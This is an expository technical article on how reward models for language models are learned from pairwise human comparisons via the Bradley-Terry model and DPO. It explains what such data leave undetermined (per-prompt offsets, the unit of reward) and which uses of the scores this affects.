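# What pairwise comparisons leave out of a learned reward: strength of preference and comparability across prompts

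## How rewards are learned from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which its developers treat as a measure of the response's quality. Chatbot developers use reward models because most people can recognise a good answer to an open question, but nobody can write a formula for one. They collect human judgements, train the network to predict them, and use its scores to select or improve a language model's responses. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preference data for a reward model, and then optimise the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model.

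*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's judgements of video clips one to two seconds long. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) applied it to language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it for summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it for the broad mix of requests that customers sent to OpenAI. Developers now combine it with other kinds of training. When a program can check the answer, they can reward correctness directly. According to Lambert, preference training is mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

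In most of this work, a person judges which of two responses is better. This ranks the responses but does not show how much better one is than the other, or whether the better one is good.

### From a judgement to a record

One of the Reddit posts in the data of Stiennon and colleagues comes from a 20-year-old who wants tips for a first date at the beach the next day. An annotator sees the post and two candidate summaries, and has to pick the one that better conveys the post to someone who will never read it. One summary mentions the date, the beach and the question of what to bring. The other adds that the couple will cycle there and that the writer is nervous. If the annotator picks the second summary, the dataset gains an entry containing the post, the chosen summary and the rejected summary. The entry has no field for whether the annotator hesitated, though some projects do collect graded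 labels such as "slightly better".

Projects collect these entries in different ways. Christiano and colleagues also let people call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the pair was not used. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four responses, so they read the prompt only once for all four. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses, then split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The pair containing the best and worst of nine responses is recorded in the same way as a pair of neighbours in the ranking.

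The judgements are also noisy. Annotators for Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT models agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the researchers on the summarisation project did so 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement is carelessness and some is honest difference of opinion, but a label doesn't show which.

### Why comparisons and not scores

Researchers could instead ask people to score each item out of ten. Christiano and colleagues decided against this mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a work on evaluating dialogue systems, offers an explanation: someone giving scores has to apply the same standard to every item, whereas someone making a comparison only has to consider two items. Keeping the standard consistent takes effort. *A practical guide and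 software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes an image-quality project whose researchers had to run eight extra experiments to put the scores from seven sessions on one scale.

Two experiments support the preference for comparisons, though less strongly than its popularity might suggest. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which used computer-generated gestures, participants finished a page of comparisons about 6 seconds faster than a page of ratings (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.8 seconds). *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared the two methods on aesthetic judgements. Individual annotators' rank correlation with the group consensus was modestly higher with comparisons (0.78 to 0.92) than with ratings (0.71 to 0.87). The larger difference was in how annotators used the rating scale. One annotator's average mark was 2.30 and another's was 3.65,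 and the share of marks at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. People who agree fairly well on an order can therefore still mean quite different things by the same mark. Neither experiment used chatbot responses, so the figures may not carry over to them.

Comparisons can help even when no human inconsistency is involved. Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, and trained once on its comparisons and once on its exact scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the scores varied so widely in size that they were hard for the network to fit. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. Comparisons are also convenient because they fit easily into existing statistical models of choice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions.

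### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard choice among these is the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who devised it for chess in the 1920s; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to

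$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability of preferring $y_1$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards, called the gap. The gap equals the log odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of preferring $y_1$ and the probability of preferring $y_2$. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the difference in points between two players gives the expected result of a game.

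To train a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into one number. The network scores the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$, and the training loss for the pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

With a gap of 1 the predicted chance of the observed choice is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31. Other gaps give these values:

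| Gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted chance of the observed choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 |

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the dataset, without anyone supplying a correct value for either score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accurately describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

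Training on a single comparison would push the gap up without limit, since a larger gap always lowers the loss, but contrary judgements prevent this. If 73 of 100 annotators chose the first summary and 27 the second, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of $\ln(73/27)$, or nearly 1. But Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically contain only one comparison for any given pair. The network has to estimate the missing frequencies from similar pairs. It can do so because a reward model is one shared function of prompt and response, whereas the classical Bradley–Terry model fits a separate parameter to each chess player, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. The shared function can also score responses that no annotator has seen.

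The formula rules out preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, because if response A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, and the unit of reward depends on an assumed noise scale, so scores need careful interpretation.

### Order, distance and a common scale

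Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. The hardness scale for minerals is ordinal because it only ranks them, so any other numbers in the same order would serve as well. Celsius and Fahrenheit set their zeros by convention, so "twice as warm" has no meaning on either scale. For example, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Differences in temperature are still meaningful. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and both are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit.

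For a reward model, ordinal information is which of two responses is better. Cardinal information is how much better one response is than another, or how good a response is on a common scale. Which of these two kinds of cardinal information a user needs determines whether they can treat a score of 2.3 as a measurement, like a thermometer reading.

Strength of preference is how much better a person thinks one response is than another, whether or not their choice shows it. For example, one prompt might ask for the safe dose of a painkiller, with one correct answer and one that is ten times too high. Another might ask for a limerick, with two answers that differ in a single rhyme. An annotator may choose without hesitation both times. The two records look alike, even though the annotator cares far more about the dose.

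The other two pieces concern how rewards compare across prompts. A reward has comparable levels if equal scores on two prompts mean equally good responses, and comparable gaps if equal gaps on two prompts mean equally large improvements. It can have either property without the other. Suppose two answers to a tax question have true qualities of 9 and 7 out of ten, and two poems have true qualities of 5 and 3. A reward model that scores each pair 1 and −1 has comparable gaps, since each gap of 2 stands for an improvement of 2. But its levels are not comparable, because the better poem, with a quality of 5, gets the same score as the better tax answer, with a quality of 9. If the scores were instead the squares of the true qualities, the tax answers would score 81 and 49, and the poems 25 and 9. Equal scores would then always mean equal quality, but the same improvement of 2 would produce a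 gap of 32 between the tax answers and 16 between the poems.

Welfare economists met this problem long ago when comparing people rather than prompts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* separates level comparisons (is Ann at least as well off as Bob?) from unit comparisons (how does Ann's gain compare in size with Bob's?), and shows that a theory can permit one while excluding the other. It adds zero comparisons, which place someone above or below a fixed point. The counterpart for a reward model is an anchor, such as an option to reject every response. Kenneth Arrow, who founded the field, held that comparisons of welfare between people have no meaning. Reward modelling starts from a similar position for the more practical reason that annotators normally never compare a response to one prompt with a response to another. Pairwise comparisons spare annotators from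 having to keep a steady standard, but comparable levels would require one.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

Reinforcement learning does change it. The language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, writes a response, receives a score, and undergoes a small adjustment that makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself the process tends to drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full reward is

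$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of drift in units of reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has made a response ten times as likely as it was, the response loses 0.23. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model was reliable, and it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering.

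Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solved for the reward, this gives

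$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is practically impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison share it, and it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains can go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

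The comparisons now train the policy itself, and $\beta$ times the log ratio serves as an implicit reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one has an implicit reward gap of 0.14, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 53% and a loss of 0.63. A gap of 1 would require raising the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000. Slight changes in the probability of each word can produce this factor, because the probability of a long response is a product over hundreds of words.

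## What comparison data determine and what they leave free

Suppose annotators compared every pair of responses to a prompt so many times that a developer knew the exact probability of each choice. More than one reward function would still predict those probabilities perfectly. A quantity that data can narrow down but never fully determine is partially identifiable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the ambiguity of a data source by listing the changes to a reward function that would leave the data unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the gap between the rewards of two responses, so the list includes any change that preserves those gaps.

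### A free constant for every prompt

Take a reward function $r$ and add a quantity $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt and not on the response:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x).$$

The gap between two responses to the same prompt is then

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + C(x) - r(x,y_2) - C(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The predicted probability depends only on this gap, and the loss depends only on the probability. Every record therefore has the same loss under $r'$ as under $r$, and so does the whole dataset. A model that scores two limericks 2.3 and 1.3 predicts that 73% of people will prefer the first. It would predict the same with scores of 102.3 and 101.3, or −7.7 and −8.7.

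$C(x)$ is the prompt's offset, and it can vary arbitrarily from prompt to prompt. If a developer drew a random number for each prompt and added it to the scores of all responses to that prompt, accuracy on held-out comparisons would not change. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancelled in the derivation of DPO because it is also an offset.

If the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly, the comparison probabilities determine the reward up to one additive constant for each connected part of the comparison graph. In this graph, each point is a response, and a line joins two points if annotators compared them. If two reward functions, $r$ and $r'$, predict the same probability for every line, they also have the same reward gap across it, because the logistic function is strictly increasing. The difference $r' - r$ is then the same at both ends of each line. It is therefore constant over each connected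 part, but it can differ between parts because no line joins them. With $n$ points in $k$ connected parts, the comparisons fix $n - k$ independent gaps and leave $k$ constants free.

Chess players usually form one connected part, because a chain of opponents links any two of them. Their scores share a single free constant, which statisticians set by convention. In their survey, Fang and colleagues mention two common choices, making the scores sum to zero or giving one chosen player a score of zero. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models, is similar. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, count 130 models there and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 for the average model.

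In the graph for a reward model, no line joins responses to different prompts, because annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. The graph therefore has at least as many separate parts as there are prompts. With 10,000 prompts and two responses to each, there are 20,000 scores. The comparisons fix the 10,000 gaps between paired scores, but any constant can still be added to both scores for a prompt, which leaves 10,000 constants free.

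There can be even more free constants than prompts. As Sun and colleagues note, a typical dataset compares each response only once. If a prompt has four responses and annotators compare A with B and C with D, that prompt has two free constants, and the comparisons alone don't determine whether A is better than C. Rankings such as those of Ouyang and colleagues avoid this problem by linking all of a prompt's responses to each other, but they don't link one prompt to another. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning strength of preference, gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code. Such data provide no basis for comparing a poem with a program.

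A direct comparison between responses to two prompts would link the prompts and leave one fewer constant undetermined, so 9,999 well-placed comparisons could connect all 10,000 prompts. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt. The difficulty is that an annotator would have to decide whether a limerick is better as a limerick than a tax answer is as a tax answer.

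Skalse and colleagues prove related results for tasks that unfold over many steps, such as a robot's movements. With logistic noise and unlimited data, comparisons of complete runs determine each run's total reward up to an added constant, which is the same for every starting point. The constant is shared because their setting allows comparisons between runs with different starts. If people compared only runs with the same start, as annotators of chatbot responses do, each start would have its own constant. If people can also compare fragments of any length, including an empty fragment with a total reward of zero, the comparisons determine the constant too. Ordinary comparisons of chatbot responses include no equivalent of the empty fragment.

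### The unit of reward

The gaps have an ambiguity of their own. One way to arrive at the Bradley-Terry model is to suppose that each response has a true value $u$, that a random disturbance of typical size $s$ adds to it whenever someone judges it, and that the person picks the response with the higher total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, then

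$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\frac{u_1 - u_2}{s}\right).$$

The number $s$ is the noise scale. The disturbance could be day-to-day variation in one person's judgment. In Sun and colleagues' account, each annotator is perfectly consistent, and the disturbances are personal biases that differ between annotators. The formula is the same in both cases, so a choice rate of 73% may come from one person who wavers or from several people who disagree.

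Only the ratio $u/s$ affects the probability. A true gap of 4 with a noise scale of 4 gives $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, and so does a true gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise proves that when a network predicts both an average reward and a spread for each response, with normally distributed noise, multiplying every average and every spread by the same positive number leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. The usual reward model avoids the problem by setting $s$ to 1. This makes the noise the unit of measurement, so a gap of 1 means that people choose the better response 73% of the time.

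Together, the two ambiguities mean that even with perfect data a reward model recovers at best

$$r(x,y) = \frac{u(x,y)}{s(x)} + C(x),$$

where the noise scale $s(x)$ may depend on the prompt. If it is the same for all prompts, every learned gap is the true gap divided by the same number. The gaps then resemble distances on a map whose scale has been torn off: a road twice as long on paper is twice as long on the ground, though nobody can tell how many kilometres that is. Gaps are comparable up to one common unit.

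If the noise scale varies, they are not, and people do differ in how consistently they choose, as Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found for a visual task. Here is an invented case with two prompts:

| Prompt | True values of the two responses | Noise scale | Preference for the better one | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax question | 9 and 7 | 1 | 88% | 2 |
| Poem | 7 and 3 | 4 | 73% | 1 |

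The better poem is an improvement of 4 and the better tax answer an improvement of 2, yet the learned gap is twice as large for the tax answers. More judgements would only confirm that the better tax answer wins 88% of its comparisons and the better poem 73%. Learned gaps are therefore comparable across prompts only if the noise scale is the same for every prompt, and comparing reward levels also requires the offset to be the same.

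Xing writes the same model with a multiplier in place of $1/s$ and interprets it as attention. Two responses may split annotators evenly because they are about equally good, or because one contains a serious error that few people notice. The labels depend only on the product of the multiplier and the true gap, so both cases can produce the same labels. If the multiplier can differ from pair to pair, even perfectly known choice probabilities would fix only the order of the true values. Any values that rank the responses in the same order as the majority choices can reproduce the data exactly, with each pair's multiplier equal to its observed log odds divided by the difference in values. If annotators also have default leanings, such as a habit of choosing whichever response appears first, and these too can differ freely from pair to pair, any values can fit the data.

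Uneven noise can produce a wrong ranking. In an example from Xing, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, perhaps because C's fault is obvious only beside B. The majority picks the better response in every pair, but the log odds are about 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0. No three scores can reproduce them, because the gaps from A to B and from B to C add up to 2.4, while the gap from A to C should be 0.4. The Bradley-Terry fit can only approximate these log odds, and it puts B above A.

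If the model holds, the log odds around any closed loop of comparisons must add up to zero, which can be checked against data. In votes from Chatbot Arena, Xing found a small but statistically significant departure from this rule, though pooling different voters and prompts could also have caused it. The check cannot detect noise that varies only between prompts, because dividing all the gaps for one prompt by the same number leaves a sum of zero unchanged, and no loop passes through two prompts.

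### The shape of the curve

So far the choice probability has been a logistic function of the gap. Louis Thurstone's older model, from 1927, uses the cumulative normal curve instead, which results from normally distributed disturbances. Each curve converts choice rates into gaps differently. The table takes the gap behind a 73% choice rate as the unit in both models:

| Choice rate | Gap under the logistic curve | Gap under the normal curve |
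|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

The two models' curves nearly agree up to 90% and separate after that. A 99% preference is 4.6 times as strong as a 73% preference under one model and 3.8 times as strong under the other. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data very similarly. The choice between them therefore matters little for a ranking, but ordinary data seldom show which model spaces large gaps correctly.

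In principle, a chain of comparisons can help show which curve relates reward gaps to choice rates. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. The logistic model predicts that they will prefer A to C 88.0% of the time, and the normal model predicts 89.0%. Even if the first two rates were known exactly, it would take about 4,000 judgements of A against C for the difference between the predictions to reach twice the standard error. A prompt with only two responses has no chain, only a single choice rate, which any rising curve can match with some reward gap.

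Careless annotators change the curve as well. Suppose 30% of the labels come from people who choose at random. A true choice rate of 73% becomes 66%, and 99% becomes 84%. The log odds fall from 1.0 to 0.7 and from 4.6 to 1.7, so the ratio between the two gaps drops from 4.6 to 2.5. The order stays the same, so a good ranking is weak evidence that the distances are right. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, a study of how schools can rank essays by comparing them in pairs, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) found in simulations with moderate noise that replacing 30% of outcomes with random choices had little effect on the ranking.

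Skalse and colleagues stress that what comparisons reveal depends heavily on the assumed noise. In their theorems, comparisons reveal cardinal information because the probability of a mistake falls in a known way as the gap in reward grows, and because unlimited data reveal that probability exactly. Comparisons from an annotator who sometimes makes mistakes can therefore be more informative than error-free ones. If people always chose the option with the higher total reward, the data would reveal the order of the options but leave their spacing open to many different transformations.

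### One judgement per pair

Many real comparisons are close to this error-free case, including the earlier choices between two painkiller doses and between two limericks. *GaugeVLM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from models that estimate distances in images, where an answer wrong by ten centimetres and one wrong by ten metres receive the same "rejected" label. Labels that never vary for a pair are compatible with any sufficiently large reward gap.

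When annotators judge each pair only once, the labels have no opportunity to vary. A short calculation shows how little one label reveals about magnitude. Suppose the true gap is either $+m$ or $-m$, with equal chances. The probability that someone chooses the response on the left is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(m/s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-m/s) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever $m$ is. A single choice is evidence about the sign of the gap and none at all about its size.

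Xing confirmed this with data from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gaps were known. On average, each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. (One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.) The task tested perception, not taste, and had a correct answer, but the calculation above applies to any symmetric choice.

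Repeated judgements reveal the gap in units of noise, but it takes many of them, especially when the gap is large. After 100 judgements of one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.2 if the true choice rate is 73% and about 1 if it is 99%, because a single contrary vote then changes the estimate a lot. When the gap is small, even its sign is uncertain. Xing derives a bound showing that if the gap is a tenth of the noise scale, it takes at least 324 judgements to say which response is better with a 5% risk of error. In educational assessment, Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 101 datasets which suggested that about ten comparisons per essay are generally enough for a reliable scale, whereas reward modelling usually has one per response.

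With so little data, the standard loss often has no minimum. Suppose a model ranks three training pairs correctly, with reward gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2. Its average loss is 0.30. Multiplying every reward by 2 lowers the loss to 0.15, and multiplying by 10 lowers it to 0.002. Statisticians call such data separable, meaning that some reward function gets every label right. Scaling up that function always lowers the loss further.

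The estimates are finite exactly when, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Lester Ford found this condition in 1957, and the survey by Fang and colleagues restates it. A chess player who wins every game violates the condition, so the player's estimated strength grows without limit. Two responses that annotators have compared only once always violate it, because one of them has never won.

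Something other than the data must then set the scale. One option is a penalty on large rewards, known as a ridge penalty. For a single comparison, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(r_c - r_r) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(r_c^2 + r_r^2\right),$$

where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the lowest point is at a gap of 2.1, and with $\lambda$ at 0.01 it is at 3.9. The developer's choice of $\lambda$ has moved the predicted preference from 89% to 98%, and it has done so equally for the painkiller and the limerick. The penalty also fixes the offset, since it makes the two rewards equal and opposite. In both respects it supplies a convention and no information.

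Stopping early has a similar effect. If plain gradient descent adjusted the two scores directly, the gap between them would eventually grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times as long would add about 2.3 to it.

A neural network learns from similar pairs instead of adjusting each score separately. *ResponseRank* attributes the finite and often meaningful score gaps of ordinary reward models to regularisation and to the network's smoothness, which means that similar responses receive similar scores. Smoothness can help recover some information about preference strength even from error-free labels. In one of the paper's experiments, each item was a list of 20 random attributes, a randomly generated network supplied its true value, and the label always favoured the item with the higher value. After training on just 50 such comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model produced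 distances whose correlation with the true distances averaged 0.53.

The labels for any one pair still did not record how strongly one item was preferred. The information about strength came from combining many pairs with an assumption about the reward's form. This is clearest when the reward is a weighted sum of attributes, because enough error-free comparisons then determine the relative weights, and therefore how large one gap in reward is relative to another. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, because their true reward has no known form. The experiment also allowed any two items to be compared, so it provides no evidence about the offsets between prompts.

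### Where a network's levels come from

The comparisons leave the offsets free, yet a trained reward model gives every response a definite score. A simple model shows how. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \phi_k(x,y)$, where the features $\phi_k$ might be the length of the response, its correctness and the topic of the prompt. After one comparison with gap $g$, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes each weight by

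$$\Delta w_k = \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\,\big(\phi_k(x,y_c) - \phi_k(x,y_r)\big).$$

Training doesn't change the weight of a feature that is the same for both responses, such as the topic. The weight keeps its random initial value unless the developers use weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights towards zero. The same applies to a constant added to every score, so these parts of a score's level come from initialisation and regularisation.

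Features that differ between responses to the same prompt can also shift scores between prompts. Suppose annotators tend to prefer longer answers, and the model learns to add 0.5 for every hundred words. If all the responses to an essay prompt have about 800 words and all the responses to a factual question have about ten, the essays will score about 4 points higher, even though nobody has compared an essay with a factual answer. If that difference were interpreted like a difference between two responses to the same prompt, it would mean that 98% of people prefer the essays.

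A language model has no fixed list of features, and its weights process the prompt and the response together. An update that separates the scores of two responses to one prompt therefore also shifts the scores of responses to other prompts, by amounts that depend on which inputs the network represents similarly. Each prompt's score offset is a by-product of these shared weights.

Differences in learned reward across prompts could still happen to be informative. If correctness and clarity were worth the same on every prompt, and nothing else about a prompt mattered, a network that had learned their worth from comparisons within prompts could apply it across them. But comparisons within prompts can't test this assumption about people's values. Assuming that the true reward is smooth isn't enough to make rewards comparable across prompts either. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward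 is sufficiently regular, a suitable network can learn the choice probabilities and, through them, the reward up to an additive constant, but their setting allows the two responses to come from different prompts. When the responses always share a prompt, one can add any smooth function of the prompt to the true reward, and the result is just as smooth and fits the comparisons just as well.

Random choices in training can therefore affect the scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size per task, using five random seeds for pretraining and five for preference training. On held-out comparisons of summaries and of chatbot answers, the models' accuracies had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more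 than half the time. An offset can't affect which response scores highest, so the models disagreed about the gaps, even though the data constrain the gaps more than the offsets.

Eisenstein and colleagues added a mild form of centering to deal with the offsets when they combined several reward models into one. To see why offsets matter here, suppose one model scores two responses 10 and 9, while another scores them 0 and 3. If a cautious developer takes the lower score for each response, the combined scores are 0 and 3, and the second response ranks higher. Subtracting 20 from both of the first model's scores doesn't change how well it fits its training data, but the combined scores become −10 and −11, and the first response ranks higher.

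## Which uses of a reward need the missing information

An unknown constant matters only if it can change what a developer does with the scores. Skalse and colleagues formalize this by treating data as sufficient for a purpose if every reward function that fits them leads to the same result, even if the functions themselves differ. If the data leave a quantity too ambiguous for a purpose, anything computed from that quantity alone is also too ambiguous, so later processing cannot restore the missing information.

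Comparisons within prompts cannot detect an offset or, if the noise scale may differ between prompts, a positive factor that multiplies all the rewards for one prompt. Such a factor makes the units unequal, so that a gap of 1 stands for a larger improvement on one prompt than on another. Common uses of a reward differ in which of these changes they tolerate:

| Use | What it needs | Do offsets matter? | Do unequal units matter? |
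|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N within a prompt | Order within the prompt | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Comparable gaps | No | Yes |
| Comparing two models' average scores on the same prompts | Comparable gaps | No | Yes |
| Keeping only pairs with a large gap | Comparable gaps | No | Yes |
| Sampling until another response would not repay its cost | Comparable gaps | No | Yes |
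| Refusing to answer when every score is below zero | A zero with the same meaning on every prompt | Yes | No |
| Stopping at a fixed score, or filtering data by one | Comparable levels | Yes | Yes |

### Picking the best response to a prompt

Best-of-N sampling compares a score only with other scores for the same prompt. Any transformation that keeps their order leaves the choice unchanged, even if the transformation differs between prompts. If three limericks score 2.3, 1.3 and 0.4, changing those scores to 100, 7 and −2 still selects the same limerick. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is the best possible one for best-of-N sampling, because its highest-scoring candidate always has the highest true reward.

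Sun and colleagues argue more generally that a reward model only has to be right up to an increasing transformation, because the aim is to find good responses, not to predict choice probabilities. Their condition is stronger than best-of-N requires because it also covers pairs of responses to different prompts, so a good limerick has to score higher than a mediocre tax answer. A reward that met this condition would have levels that are comparable across prompts, which comparisons within prompts cannot guarantee. But reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores, and these might still not be comparable, for example if each score were the square of the response's true quality.

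### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the formula behind DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty weights each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. For two responses to the same prompt, the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

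The best policy depends only on the gaps between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so adding the same offset to all of those rewards doesn't change it, as Rafailov and colleagues also prove. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so an offset of 50 raises the average reward in the objective by 50 on that prompt, whatever the policy does.

The scale of the rewards matters only in combination with $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Either doubling all the rewards or halving $\beta$ raises that factor to $e^4$, or about 55. If the two responses started out equally likely, the better one ends at 88% without either change and 98% with one of them. If it started at 1% against 99%, it ends at 7% without either change and 36% with one.

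An unknown unit that is the same for all prompts is therefore not a major obstacle, because developers choose $\beta$ by trial. But it means that a $\beta$ that worked with one reward model may be far too weak or too strong with another.

No single $\beta$ can correct for units that differ between prompts. In the earlier example, the tax answers had a true gap of 2 and a learned gap of 2, while the poems had a true gap of 4 and a learned gap of 1. If each response starts at 50% probability and $\beta$ is 0.5, training moves the better tax answer to 98% and the better poem to 88%. The average true value rises by $0.48 \times 2$ on the tax question and $0.38 \times 4$ on the poem, or 2.49 in total.

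With the true gaps and $\beta$ at 1, the two percentages swap. The total KL divergence is the same as before, but the true value rises by 2.69. In this case, using units that are wrong by a factor of four loses about 8% of the possible gain.

Little is lost because the policy can improve on both prompts at once. If $\beta$ were close to zero, the better response would take nearly all the probability on each prompt, and knowing which response is better would be enough. The size of the gap in reward matters when the policy can't give its best response on every prompt, whether because its drift is limited or because it uses the same weights for all prompts.

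### When an improvement on one prompt costs another

Whitfill and Slocum analyse this conflict in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. In their setting, a language model assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses, and a developer has preferences over whole models. The developer can choose only from a feasible set of models that the network can represent and that are close enough to the pretrained one. (A KL penalty is one way of defining such a set, since penalising drift is equivalent to capping it.) The data are the developer's ordinal labels for pairs of responses. They prove that no algorithm using only such labels returns the most preferred feasible model for every feasible set and every possible preference.

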